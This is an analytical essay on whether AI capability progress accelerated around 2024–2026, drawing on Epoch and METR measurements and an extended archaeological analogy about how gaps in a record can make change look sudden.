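Epoch AI used this approach in its April 2026 study. It took four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. To each it fitted eight curves:

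- one straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that could bend once, if BIC justified the bend
- five curves that steepen smoothly, ranging from one that barely outpaces a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. It scored the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether removing a single data point, or a short block of them, would change which curve scored best.

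It also prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of releases can make progress look faster than it is. One version kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, one holding it level until the next record and the other drawing a gradual rise between records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

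Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted the three accelerating measures best overall, and one straight line predicted WeirdML best.

This is stronger evidence of an acceleration than the AIC and BIC comparison, because a curve that only follows past errors should predict badly. But hiding data does not remove hindsight, because Epoch chose to split the models by reasoning in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done well. Over the same few months, developers also began using more computing time for each answer and more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning. Epoch acknowledges that these changes overlapped, so its result cannot show which of them mattered.

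The shortage of early WeirdML data matters even more here, because the first batch that Epoch used for fitting ran to January 2025, four months after reasoning models arrived. A test with so little data from before their arrival has low statistical power and could easily miss a real change. Better validation also wouldn't show that the positive results hold beyond the mostly checkable tasks they came from.

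### A jump that looks like an early bend

The spring 2024 breakpoint seems about five months too early for reasoning models to have caused the acceleration. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024.

This could be because the bent line must stay connected. If scores jump in September 2024, a line that cannot jump has to start climbing sooner to reach them. The separate lines that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models and other models in September 2026 give a rough idea of the size of this effect. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 on the ECI and the other line was at 132.6. Extended backward, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before the public had any reasoning models. So a jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress would produce a breakpoint at roughly the spring date.

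Among non-reasoning models, the record score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). It then rose by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. This looks like an acceleration that began at about the time of the fitted break, even though these models did no long reasoning. Some of the new training methods may already have been helping ordinary models, or GPT-4's score may be too high. Its 90% interval reaches down to 120.8, and a true score near that would put the first year's gain at almost 6 points. The estimated start of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on one uncertain score at the beginning of the series.

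These analyses may also need repeating, because they all appeared before the ECI's fitting procedure changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the change to November 4, 2026.

### The S-curve that predicted a plateau

None of Epoch's eight curves levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025.

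This S-curve is symmetrical, so it reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for the leading models around that date were between about 90 and 110 minutes, which would put the ceiling between three and four hours.

The S-curve fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favored the S-curve. They had fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, mistaking 4 minutes for 8 is as bad as mistaking 80 for 160. With squared error in minutes, the second mistake counts 400 times as much, so a curve can score better by fitting the last few models closely, even if it fits the rest poorly.

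Another reason METR gives for avoiding S-curves is that the early part of one looks just like an exponential. Suppose two S-curves both start at 1 and at first roughly double every period, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three periods they reach 7.5 and 7.9, and time-horizon measurements are too rough to tell them apart.

Later models soon passed the projected ceiling. METR had published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper came out, but its interval was wide enough to include three hours. The February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was conclusive because the lower end of its interval was 5 hours.

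Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, that each follow an S-curve. They found that the basic language model's improvement slowed from November 2024, and they expected reasoning to start slowing in June 2026. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially for a long time and then flatten after the last one does. On this view, steady exponential progress depends on new breakthroughs, so a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming there will be another.

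That model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened only afterward. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.7 hours and doubling every seven months gives roughly 5 to 6 hours by July, but Opus 4.6's horizon was already an estimated 12 hours in February. Both the two-part model and the seven-month exponential were therefore too low before the plateau was due. Performance on tasks that a computer can check has shown no sign of flattening since July. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November, but they used a new set of tasks, so their results are hard to compare exactly with the earlier horizons.

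Ge and colleagues said they were showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. The seven-month exponential also missed, which supports their point. The failure of these particular ceilings does not rule out a higher one.

### Sizing a jump in years of progress

A break test is designed to find a change in pace. The size of a single jump can be judged by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. The research group AI Impacts used this measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a survey of technological history. If a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

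Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a real example of a jump combined with an acceleration. The highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, raised it by nearly 60 degrees, equal to about 140 years of progress at that rate. It then rose by about 5.7 degrees a year. Nuclear weapons were a far bigger jump, equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

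The measured size of a jump depends on how the analyst extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend is extended as an exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it is extended as a hyperbola.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 12 of them (32%) had at least one jump that clearly departed from a well-established trend and equaled a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Only 1.4% of new data points produced such a jump. The researchers had mostly looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Two of the trends were in AI, and neither AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, nor any chess program from 1984 to 2018 was more than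 ten years ahead of its trend.

The survey is good reason to doubt a claim that a new system is a century ahead of its time, but it is much weaker evidence about the smaller jumps that AI forecasters argue over. When o1-mini came out, it scored 6.6 points above the previous ECI record, set 12 weeks earlier. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6.4 points a year, so by the AI Impacts method o1-mini was about ten months early. To be ten years early, the smallest jump the survey counted, it would have needed a lead of more than 60 points. Only 36 points separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, which came out more than three years later. When progress is this fast, a jump could upset every current forecast and still fall below the survey's ten-year threshold.

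## How loss, dating limits and uneven digging create sudden appearances

Archaeological finds are not a fair sample of what happened, although tests for a break assume that they are. Destruction, dating errors and uneven excavation have all degraded the early part of the record more than the late part. A practice that people kept up for 100,000 years can therefore look as if it began halfway through that period.

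### Old sites disappear

Erosion, decay and later building destroy most of what people leave behind. Archaeologists call this taphonomic loss. Because of it, a shortage of early sites could mean either that few people lived then or that few of their sites have survived.

Perreault (2019), in *The Quality of the Archaeological Record*, describes how the archaeologist Todd Surovell and colleagues separated the two explanations by looking at volcanoes. The number of eruptions doesn't depend on the number of people, and eruptions leave traces both on land, where deposits wear away, and in the Greenland ice, where they don't. The ice shows a fairly constant rate of eruptions over the past 40,000 years. On land, deposits become exponentially more common toward the present, much as archaeological sites do. Surovell's team used the land deposits to estimate how likely a site is to disappear in any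 one year:

chance of loss = 1.3925309 / (2176.4 + age in years)

A new site has a 0.06% chance of disappearing in its first year. After 10,000 years, the yearly chance falls to 0.01%, because sediment has usually covered the site and protects it. Multiplying a site's chances of surviving each year gives its chance of lasting to the present, which is about (2176.4 / (2176.4 + age))^1.39, with age in years. The table applies this formula to 1,000 sites of each age.

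| Age in years | Sites left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91 |
| 20,000 | 39 |
| 40,000 | 16 |
| 50,000 | 12 |
| 80,000 | 6 |

If people had lived the same way 40,000 and 10,000 years ago, nearly six times as many sites would survive from the later date. The last two rows are less certain because the volcanic data cover only 40,000 years. Perreault also warns that rates of loss vary by region.

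But this kind of loss is gradual. It would make the number of surviving sites rise by only about a third between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. A later curve, from *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages* (Bluhm and Surovell 2018), implies heavier losses overall, with about 6% of sites surviving 10,000 years and 1.2% surviving 40,000, but it gives almost the same rise over the same period, 30%. Loss can produce a long, slow increase in finds, but it cannot produce a sudden surge at that date without an unusual local event, such as a river washing away every older deposit.

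Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts*, corrected for loss in the record of symbolic objects from Africa, Europe and Asia. The peak between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago remained, and no gradual increase appeared before it.

### First finds come late

Paleontologists have a similar problem with extinctions. The last known fossil of a species is almost always older than the last living animal, because finding one of the very last individuals is so unlikely. Even if many species die out at once, their last fossils have different ages, so the extinction looks gradual. This is called the Signor-Lipps effect, after the two paleontologists who described it in 1982. On Seymour Island in Antarctica, for example, a thorough search of the uppermost rocks found ammonites (extinct shelled relatives of squid) that were younger than the last ones recorded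 in an earlier survey.

Run backward in time, the same effect makes the first known find of a practice later than its first occurrence. If the chance of making a find also rises sharply at some date, many old practices will seem to begin just after it. Suppose people had ten practices, all in use since 95,000 years ago. In each 5,000-year period, archaeologists have a 5% chance of finding evidence of any one practice if the period is before 45,000 years ago, and a 60% chance if it is later. On average, the first finds would be distributed like this:

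| Years ago | 95,000–45,000 | 45,000–40,000 | 40,000–35,000 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices found for the first time | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

First finds come nine times as fast in the 5,000 years after the change as in the 50,000 years before it, even though people's behavior stayed the same.

The effect can also make a real revolution look gradual. If ten practices began together 50,000 years ago, the earliest known finds of each would be scattered over the following millennia. But none of those finds could be older than 50,000 years. The early African finds that McBrearty and Brooks relied on are therefore still evidence against a late revolution, as long as their dates are right.

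### How much earlier a practice could have begun

The gaps between finds contain information about how much is missing. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates for Ends of Local Taxon Ranges*, used them to calculate how far back the true beginning could lie. For H finds and a confidence level C, the range extends beyond the oldest find by

(1 − C)^(−1/(H − 1)) − 1

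times the time between the oldest and youngest finds. With three finds and 95% confidence, this comes to 3.47 times the observed span. If the practice really began that early, the two older finds would both have to fall in the most recent 22% of the time between its beginning and the youngest find. For two finds at random dates, the chance of that is 22% of 22%, or about 5%. An even earlier beginning would make such late finds less likely still.

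The next table assumes that the finds span 10,000 years. The best single estimate adds one average gap between finds.

| Number of finds | Best estimate of the missing time | Missing time at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 years | up to 190,000 years |
| 3 | 5,000 years | up to 35,000 years |
| 5 | 2,500 years | up to 11,000 years |
| 10 | 1,100 years | up to 4,000 years |
| 20 | 500 years | up to 1,700 years |

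If archaeologists knew of a practice from three finds between 75,000 and 65,000 years old, those finds wouldn't rule out a start as early as 110,000 years ago, though they wouldn't be evidence for one either. Each find here is a separate dated level, so a thousand beads from one layer count as one find.

Marshall (1990) explains in *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges* that the method assumes finds are randomly spaced and people have searched the whole period equally hard. Neither is true of the Middle Stone Age. Loss thins out the oldest finds, and archaeologists have dug some periods more than others. New practices also tend to be rare at first. In a simulation by Perreault, a practice slowly became popular and then faded over 500 years. With ten known sites, the first find typically dated from more than a century after the practice began, or over a fifth of its lifetime. Even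 with 100 sites, the delay was 27 years.

When finds thin out toward the beginning of a practice, the formula puts that beginning too late. If people gave up the practice and later reinvented it, the estimate may instead be far too early, because the formula treats both periods as one continuous tradition.

Gaps in the record affect rare objects most. *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* reports that excavators at Panga ya Saidi, a cave in Kenya, recovered more than 30,000 pieces of worked stone but only 115 beads. The oldest bead found there therefore dates the start of bead making much less reliably than the oldest small stone tool dates the start of small-tool making.

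### The limit of radiocarbon dating

Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays after they die. Half of it is gone after about 5,730 years, and after 50,000 years only about one part in 400 remains. Beyond that age, too little is left to date a sample reliably.

Contamination makes matters worse, because even a little recent carbon can overwhelm what remains of the original. If 1% of the carbon in a shell is modern, the shell will appear to be about 37,000 radiocarbon years old (roughly 41,000 calendar years), whether its true age is 60,000 years or 100,000. Contaminated samples of widely different ages can therefore all appear to date from almost exactly the time of the supposed revolution.

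Until around 1970, radiocarbon dates led many archaeologists to believe that Africa's Middle Stone Age had overlapped with much of the European Upper Paleolithic, which made Africa seem to have lagged behind. Better radiocarbon work showed that many of the African layers were too old for the method, and other techniques later dated them. One of these, luminescence dating, measures the energy that sand grains slowly absorb from natural radiation. Sunlight or strong heat releases this energy, so the amount stored in a buried grain shows how long ago it was last exposed to either.

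The newer methods extended the African sequence much further back. In *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5*, Douze, Wurz and Henshilwood (2015) studied 12 layers at Blombos Cave that date from 105,000 to 90,000 years ago, about twice the age that radiocarbon can reach. The fossils and Middle Stone Age tools from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco turned out to be about 300,000 years old, not about 40,000 as researchers once thought.

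These methods are less precise, however. A luminescence date typically has an error of 5% to 10%, or about 4,000 to 7,500 years for a 75,000-year-old layer. If people at ten sites all took up beads within one century, the measured dates could still span more than 10,000 years, making an abrupt change look gradual. Radiocarbon dates for the past 40,000 years are usually much more precise, so an equally abrupt change in that period can look sharp.

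### Where people dig

Archaeologists have dug intensively in Europe since the nineteenth century and much less in most of Africa. Suppose that on both continents, one site in twenty contains ornaments. A team that excavates 200 European sites will find ornaments at about ten. A team that excavates 20 African sites will find them at about one, and has a 36% chance of finding none. If it finds none, ornaments that migrants brought from Africa will seem to have appeared suddenly in Europe.

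The region from Southeast Asia to Australia shows how more research can make the behavior of the same ancient people look more complex. Langley and colleagues (2019) describe an exponential increase in research there over three decades. Researchers found new human species, earlier dates for the arrival of people, and what was then the oldest known rock art in the world. The region had seemed poor in evidence of complex behavior, but these finds gave it a record to rival those of Africa and Europe.

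Perreault points out that excavators used to work without sieves and missed seeds and small stone chips that later teams routinely collect. They could easily have thrown out tiny beads with the soil too.

Loss could not explain the peak in symbolic objects between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, but Kelly and colleagues think uneven research could explain much of it. If they are right, the peak should shrink as archaeologists excavate more sites from before 50,000 years ago, particularly outside Europe.

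### Technologies that seemed to vanish

Small samples can also make a practice seem to die out. Suppose people made microliths continuously for 50,000 years, and archaeologists know of ten sites with microliths, scattered at random over that time. The chance that at least one gap between neighboring sites is longer than 10,000 years is about 75%. An archaeologist could easily conclude that people had lost the technology and later reinvented it.

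South African microliths seemed to follow this pattern, appearing briefly between 65,000 and 60,000 years ago and then vanishing. In most of the world, microliths are rarely older than 40,000 years. Then Brown, Marean and colleagues (2012), in *An early and enduring advanced technology originating 71,000 years ago in South Africa*, reported microliths from about 71,000 years ago at Pinnacle Point Site 5-6, on the south coast. People there had made them for about 11,000 years, mostly from stone they had heated to make it easier to work. Heat treatment had lasted for nearly 100,000 years. Brown and colleagues concluded that the small number of excavated sites in Africa best explained any apparent "flickering" of advanced technologies.

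One site more than doubled the known duration of the technology, which is good evidence that the earlier account rested on too few excavations. It is weaker evidence that the technology never vanished, because the 11,000-year span still ends about 20,000 years before microliths became more common elsewhere.

Later work at the same site gives Brown and colleagues partial support. According to *Lithic technological responses to Late Pleistocene glacial cycling at Pinnacle Point*, people continued to use silcrete, a fine-grained stone, and to blunt one edge of small tools after the cold period from about 71,000 to 57,000 years ago, but the emphasis on making blades was limited to that period. After another decade of digging, Scerri and Will still found innovations appearing and disappearing across the continent.

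A gap in the record can also make a slow change look abrupt. At Panga ya Saidi, the lasting switch to small stone tools comes right after a period, from about 73,000 to 67,000 years ago, when people may have abandoned the cave or visited only occasionally. The switch could have happened elsewhere over several thousand years, before people returned to the cave with the new tools.

### Questions the record cannot answer

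Sampling gaps also limit how precisely archaeologists can measure the speed of a change. If they have 20 sites scattered over 25,000 years, the typical gap between consecutive sites is about 870 years, so they cannot tell whether a new kind of bead spread within one lifetime or over several centuries. Perreault calculates that archaeologists should not expect gaps shorter than a human generation in records older than about 7,000 years.

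He argues that archaeologists nevertheless explain their finds by processes that work within a lifetime, such as people's beliefs, choices and social ties. Many processes could have left the same few objects, and the evidence that would distinguish them is usually gone. In *Guest Editorial* (2023), Perreault asks archaeologists to accept an explanation only when the evidence rules out its plausible rivals, not when it merely fits. By that standard, nobody has shown whether ornaments became common because of a change in the brain or in population.

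Perreault is more hopeful about questions of where and when a practice spread, and about patterns that span thousands of years and kilometers. For instance, he considers it beyond reasonable doubt that farming in Europe came from southwest Asia. The order in which ornaments reached different continents is a question of this kind, although the answer will be only as precise as the dates.

Some archaeologists reply that asking hard questions leads to better methods. Perreault answers that new methods often come from outside archaeology, regardless of what archaeologists are asking. Luminescence dating supports him, since it came from physics. But it also shows that the limits can change. In 1960 nobody could have determined whether a shell bead was 45,000 or 75,000 years old.

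### What the corrections leave unexplained

The European record shows a real change in what people left behind, which none of these problems accounts for. Excavators there have often dug Neanderthal and Upper Paleolithic layers in the same caves, so a difference in digging effort cannot explain why ornaments and carvings are so much more common in the upper layers. Loss cannot explain it either, because it would have removed only slightly more from the lower layers.

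In Africa it is harder to tell whether ornaments became routine only after about 50,000 years ago. Comparing the share of excavated layers that contain beads, instead of the number, would help. Suppose beads turn up in 2 of 40 layers from before that date and in 20 of 50 layers from after it. More digging or better survival would increase the number of layers but would not by itself raise the share with beads from 5% to 40%. The comparison would still be misleading if beads decay faster than the stone tools around them, or if excavators sieved the later layers more carefully. If the difference remained after archaeologists had checked for both problems, it would be good evidence that people began making beads much more often, but not that they had previously been unable to make them.

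## Which AI models are counted, and when

The public record of AI models has gaps, as the archaeological record does, but they come from developers' release decisions rather than decay. Developers use and test models for weeks or months before release, and they never release some of them. Outsiders usually know only the released models and plot each one at its release date. A change in release habits can therefore make progress appear to speed up or slow down even if the models are improving at a constant pace.

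### Steady progress, irregular releases

Suppose a developer's best model improves by one unit a month. The developer releases a new version every month up to month 3, then releases nothing until month 9.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model inside the company | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Best released model | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 19 | 20 |

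The model released in month 9 scores 19, exactly on the line through the first three releases. It looks like a leap next to the last public model because it is six units better, but the developer never gained more than one unit in a month.

A change in how long a developer holds its models back is harder to detect. Suppose this developer normally waits six months before releasing a finished model, then cuts the wait to one month. The next release will be five units above the old public trend, and no one will be able to tell this from a real jump using the release record alone. Progress will then continue at one unit a month, so anyone who took the rise for a lasting acceleration will overestimate future progress.

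More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, as Epoch AI warned in its April 2026 study. Suppose ability starts at zero and rises by one unit a month, and the developer releases models in months 6 and 12 and every month after that. If a graph stays level between releases, its average height is 1 in the first half-year, 7 in the second, 15.5 in the third and 21.5 in the fourth. The average rises by 6 units, then 8.5, then 6. Drawing a sloping line from each release to the next removes the extra 2.5 units.

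Frequent releases also give a developer more chances at a lucky score, and a frontier graph shows only the best one. If four models are equally good and each score has a typical error of 2 points, the best of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average.

Research can pile up, just as finished models can, and this may explain a graph of OpenAI's progress. In November 2026 the company published its record on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss falls as the predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a bent line to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and finds that loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before.

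gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers this the explanation that any other has to beat. If it is right, OpenAI's models really did improve abruptly, but the slow stretch and the fast one are both poor guides to the company's normal pace.

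The ECI shows no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use several tokens of output, which a measure of text prediction would miss.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Release dates matter less to someone who can see results for unreleased models. METR had that access for its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its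 models.

METR called its access to Anthropic "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That access included forecasts of how a future model would perform. But as Lorica notes, METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data that Anthropic chose to provide.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed evidence such as estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better training methods) and details of possible bottlenecks, saying this information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence.

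METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, but given this uncertainty, readers have no good reason to treat it as proof.

Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their finding merely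 reflected their expectations.

### The estimate and its two kinds of uncertainty

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It follows Epoch's method but adds internal Anthropic benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, or with some earlier AECI scores. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the previous 25, and that every model's score shifted slightly. Combining successive AECI charts into one trend would therefore create an artificial break, like those between older and newer benchmarks.

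Bot Mutiny reports that, by METR's estimate, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic made almost two years of ordinary progress in one year.

That interval covers random scatter around the trend in one chosen analysis, and it excludes 1, which would mean no change. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the analysis, and its lower end is close to no change. Data from more models would narrow the interval but might not narrow the range. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

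METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look too steep and 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, including the competitors' scores could understate the acceleration, and Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide.

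All these figures are for tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR also warned that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing the maximum, so the newest models, which affect the later slope most, may be the least well measured.

### A step at Claude Mythos, a steeper slope, or both

Much of the dispute is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not release to the general public. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line was rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend.

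Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only 1 point above the same line. A list of models that anyone could use would have shown ordinary progress that April, while a list that included Mythos would have shown a jump. Mythos also belonged to a new class above Opus, so the two lists differ in the kind of model as well as the date.

One outlying model can greatly change a slope. When Anthropic put the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86. When it moved the breakpoint one model later, to Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28, because the new slope then depended almost entirely on the jump to Mythos.

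The simplest reading is that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Suppose the old pace was about 15 points a year. At that pace, models from six months after Mythos would score 7 or 8 points higher than it did. At 1.9 times that pace, they would score 14 or 15 points higher. Both readings give the same score for Mythos, so only later models can distinguish between them, and many of those were still unreleased when METR did its work.

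A third reading combines the two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. With the smaller Sonnet models left out, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train the models they build with it. This raised the figure to 1.69.

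The refit is closer to METR's estimate than the figures 1.63 and 1.9 suggest. In dprkay's graphs, the Mythos trend rises by 27 to 29 points a year, and dprkay uses 29 as the recent trend when converting gaps between models into weeks of progress. The two accounts therefore project similar gains over the next year. They differ mainly in how fast they estimate Anthropic was moving before Mythos and how much of the rise since then they treat as a one-off. dprkay suspects the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently.

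When dprkay counts only Opus models, the recent slope is 34.8 points a year, which is steeper than the Mythos trend. That difference cannot last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. One explanation is that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic is using Mythos to train them, a practice called distillation. dprkay thinks this is only part of the reason.

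The data are not enough to determine which shape is right. dprkay gives no error ranges for the refits and acknowledges that noise could explain the pattern. Few models fall on either side of Mythos, and a line with both a jump and a new slope is more flexible than METR's bent line. Still, a jump with no change in slope looks unlikely, because METR and dprkay both found a steeper slope once they included the unreleased models.

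Unreleased models are harder to date because they have no release date. If an analyst plots public models at release and unreleased ones when they finish training, the unreleased ones will look too far ahead of the trend. With a two-month gap between the end of training and release, and a pace of 15 points a year, the error would be 2.5 points. This could exaggerate a speed-up but could hardly create one as large as METR's, because making a year's progress look like 30 points instead of 15 would take a dating error of a full year.

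The dates matter for safety decisions too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Two companies that sped up at different times

A frontier graph combines the records of several companies, much as a single curve for Africa combines separate regional histories. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still active, nostalgebraist argues that combining these records has misled people about the latest acceleration. On this account, the 2024 bend in the ECI was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then pulled ahead and dominated the frontier. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when it also sped up by a factor of about two, and its models then caught up with OpenAI's.

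If the frontier itself had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it is not. Each company doubled its pace once. An invented example shows how this works:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Second company | 20 | 26 | 32 | 38 | 44 | 56 | 68 | 80 | 92 |
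| Frontier | 20 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 92 |

The first company's pace doubles from 5 to 10 units per period after period 3, and the second's doubles from 6 to 12 after period 5. Someone who studied only the second company would correctly find that its pace had doubled, but the frontier's pace increases by only 17% after period 5, from 9 units per period between periods 3 and 5 to 10.5.

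This suggests a third possible reason why METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included every developer. OpenAI accelerated during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the old pace of the whole frontier already included that speed-up, and any later increase would look smaller by comparison. If so, 1.9 could be right for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry.

nostalgebraist then asks why anyone should think the second acceleration had a new cause. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI may have scaled this up in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI systems helping with research, because they were not good enough at the time.

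Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The timing fits nostalgebraist's argument less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before the trend for its models bent. The argument could still hold if Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning only later, but outsiders don't know when it began.

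The two explanations also imply different future trends. A late gain from reinforcement learning should make the trend steeper once and then leave it roughly straight, which is how nostalgebraist describes both companies' trends. If better models keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, the trend should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects that the speed-up grew from 1.5 to 2 during 2026, which would fit the second explanation, but this suspicion is based on very few models.

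### What caused the break

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the cause is much less certain. The speedup appears in Anthropic's index and, according to nostalgebraist, in the public ECI, so Anthropic's private benchmarks probably did not create it.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how it began could still be right. AI could then have become the main cause during 2026.

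METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that Anthropic bought more computing power. It does not rule out that Anthropic used the same computing power differently, for example by putting more of it into one large model or moving some from pretraining to reinforcement learning. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the usual trend for training computation while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. That would explain why Mythos was so much better than models announced after it.

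Anthropic initially gave AI little credit for Mythos. When it announced the model, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved. Human effort was also growing through hiring. dprkay points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, with one ranking it as the most important factor and the other putting it in the top two. Another researcher favored an explanation that readers cannot assess because it appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

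*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should be seeing something similar, since its models are not far behind. According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers' use of AI tools has risen by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled off. This is only a weak reason to doubt that Anthropic's pace doubled, because computing power may limit how many experiments researchers can run, and AI could still help them choose better ones.

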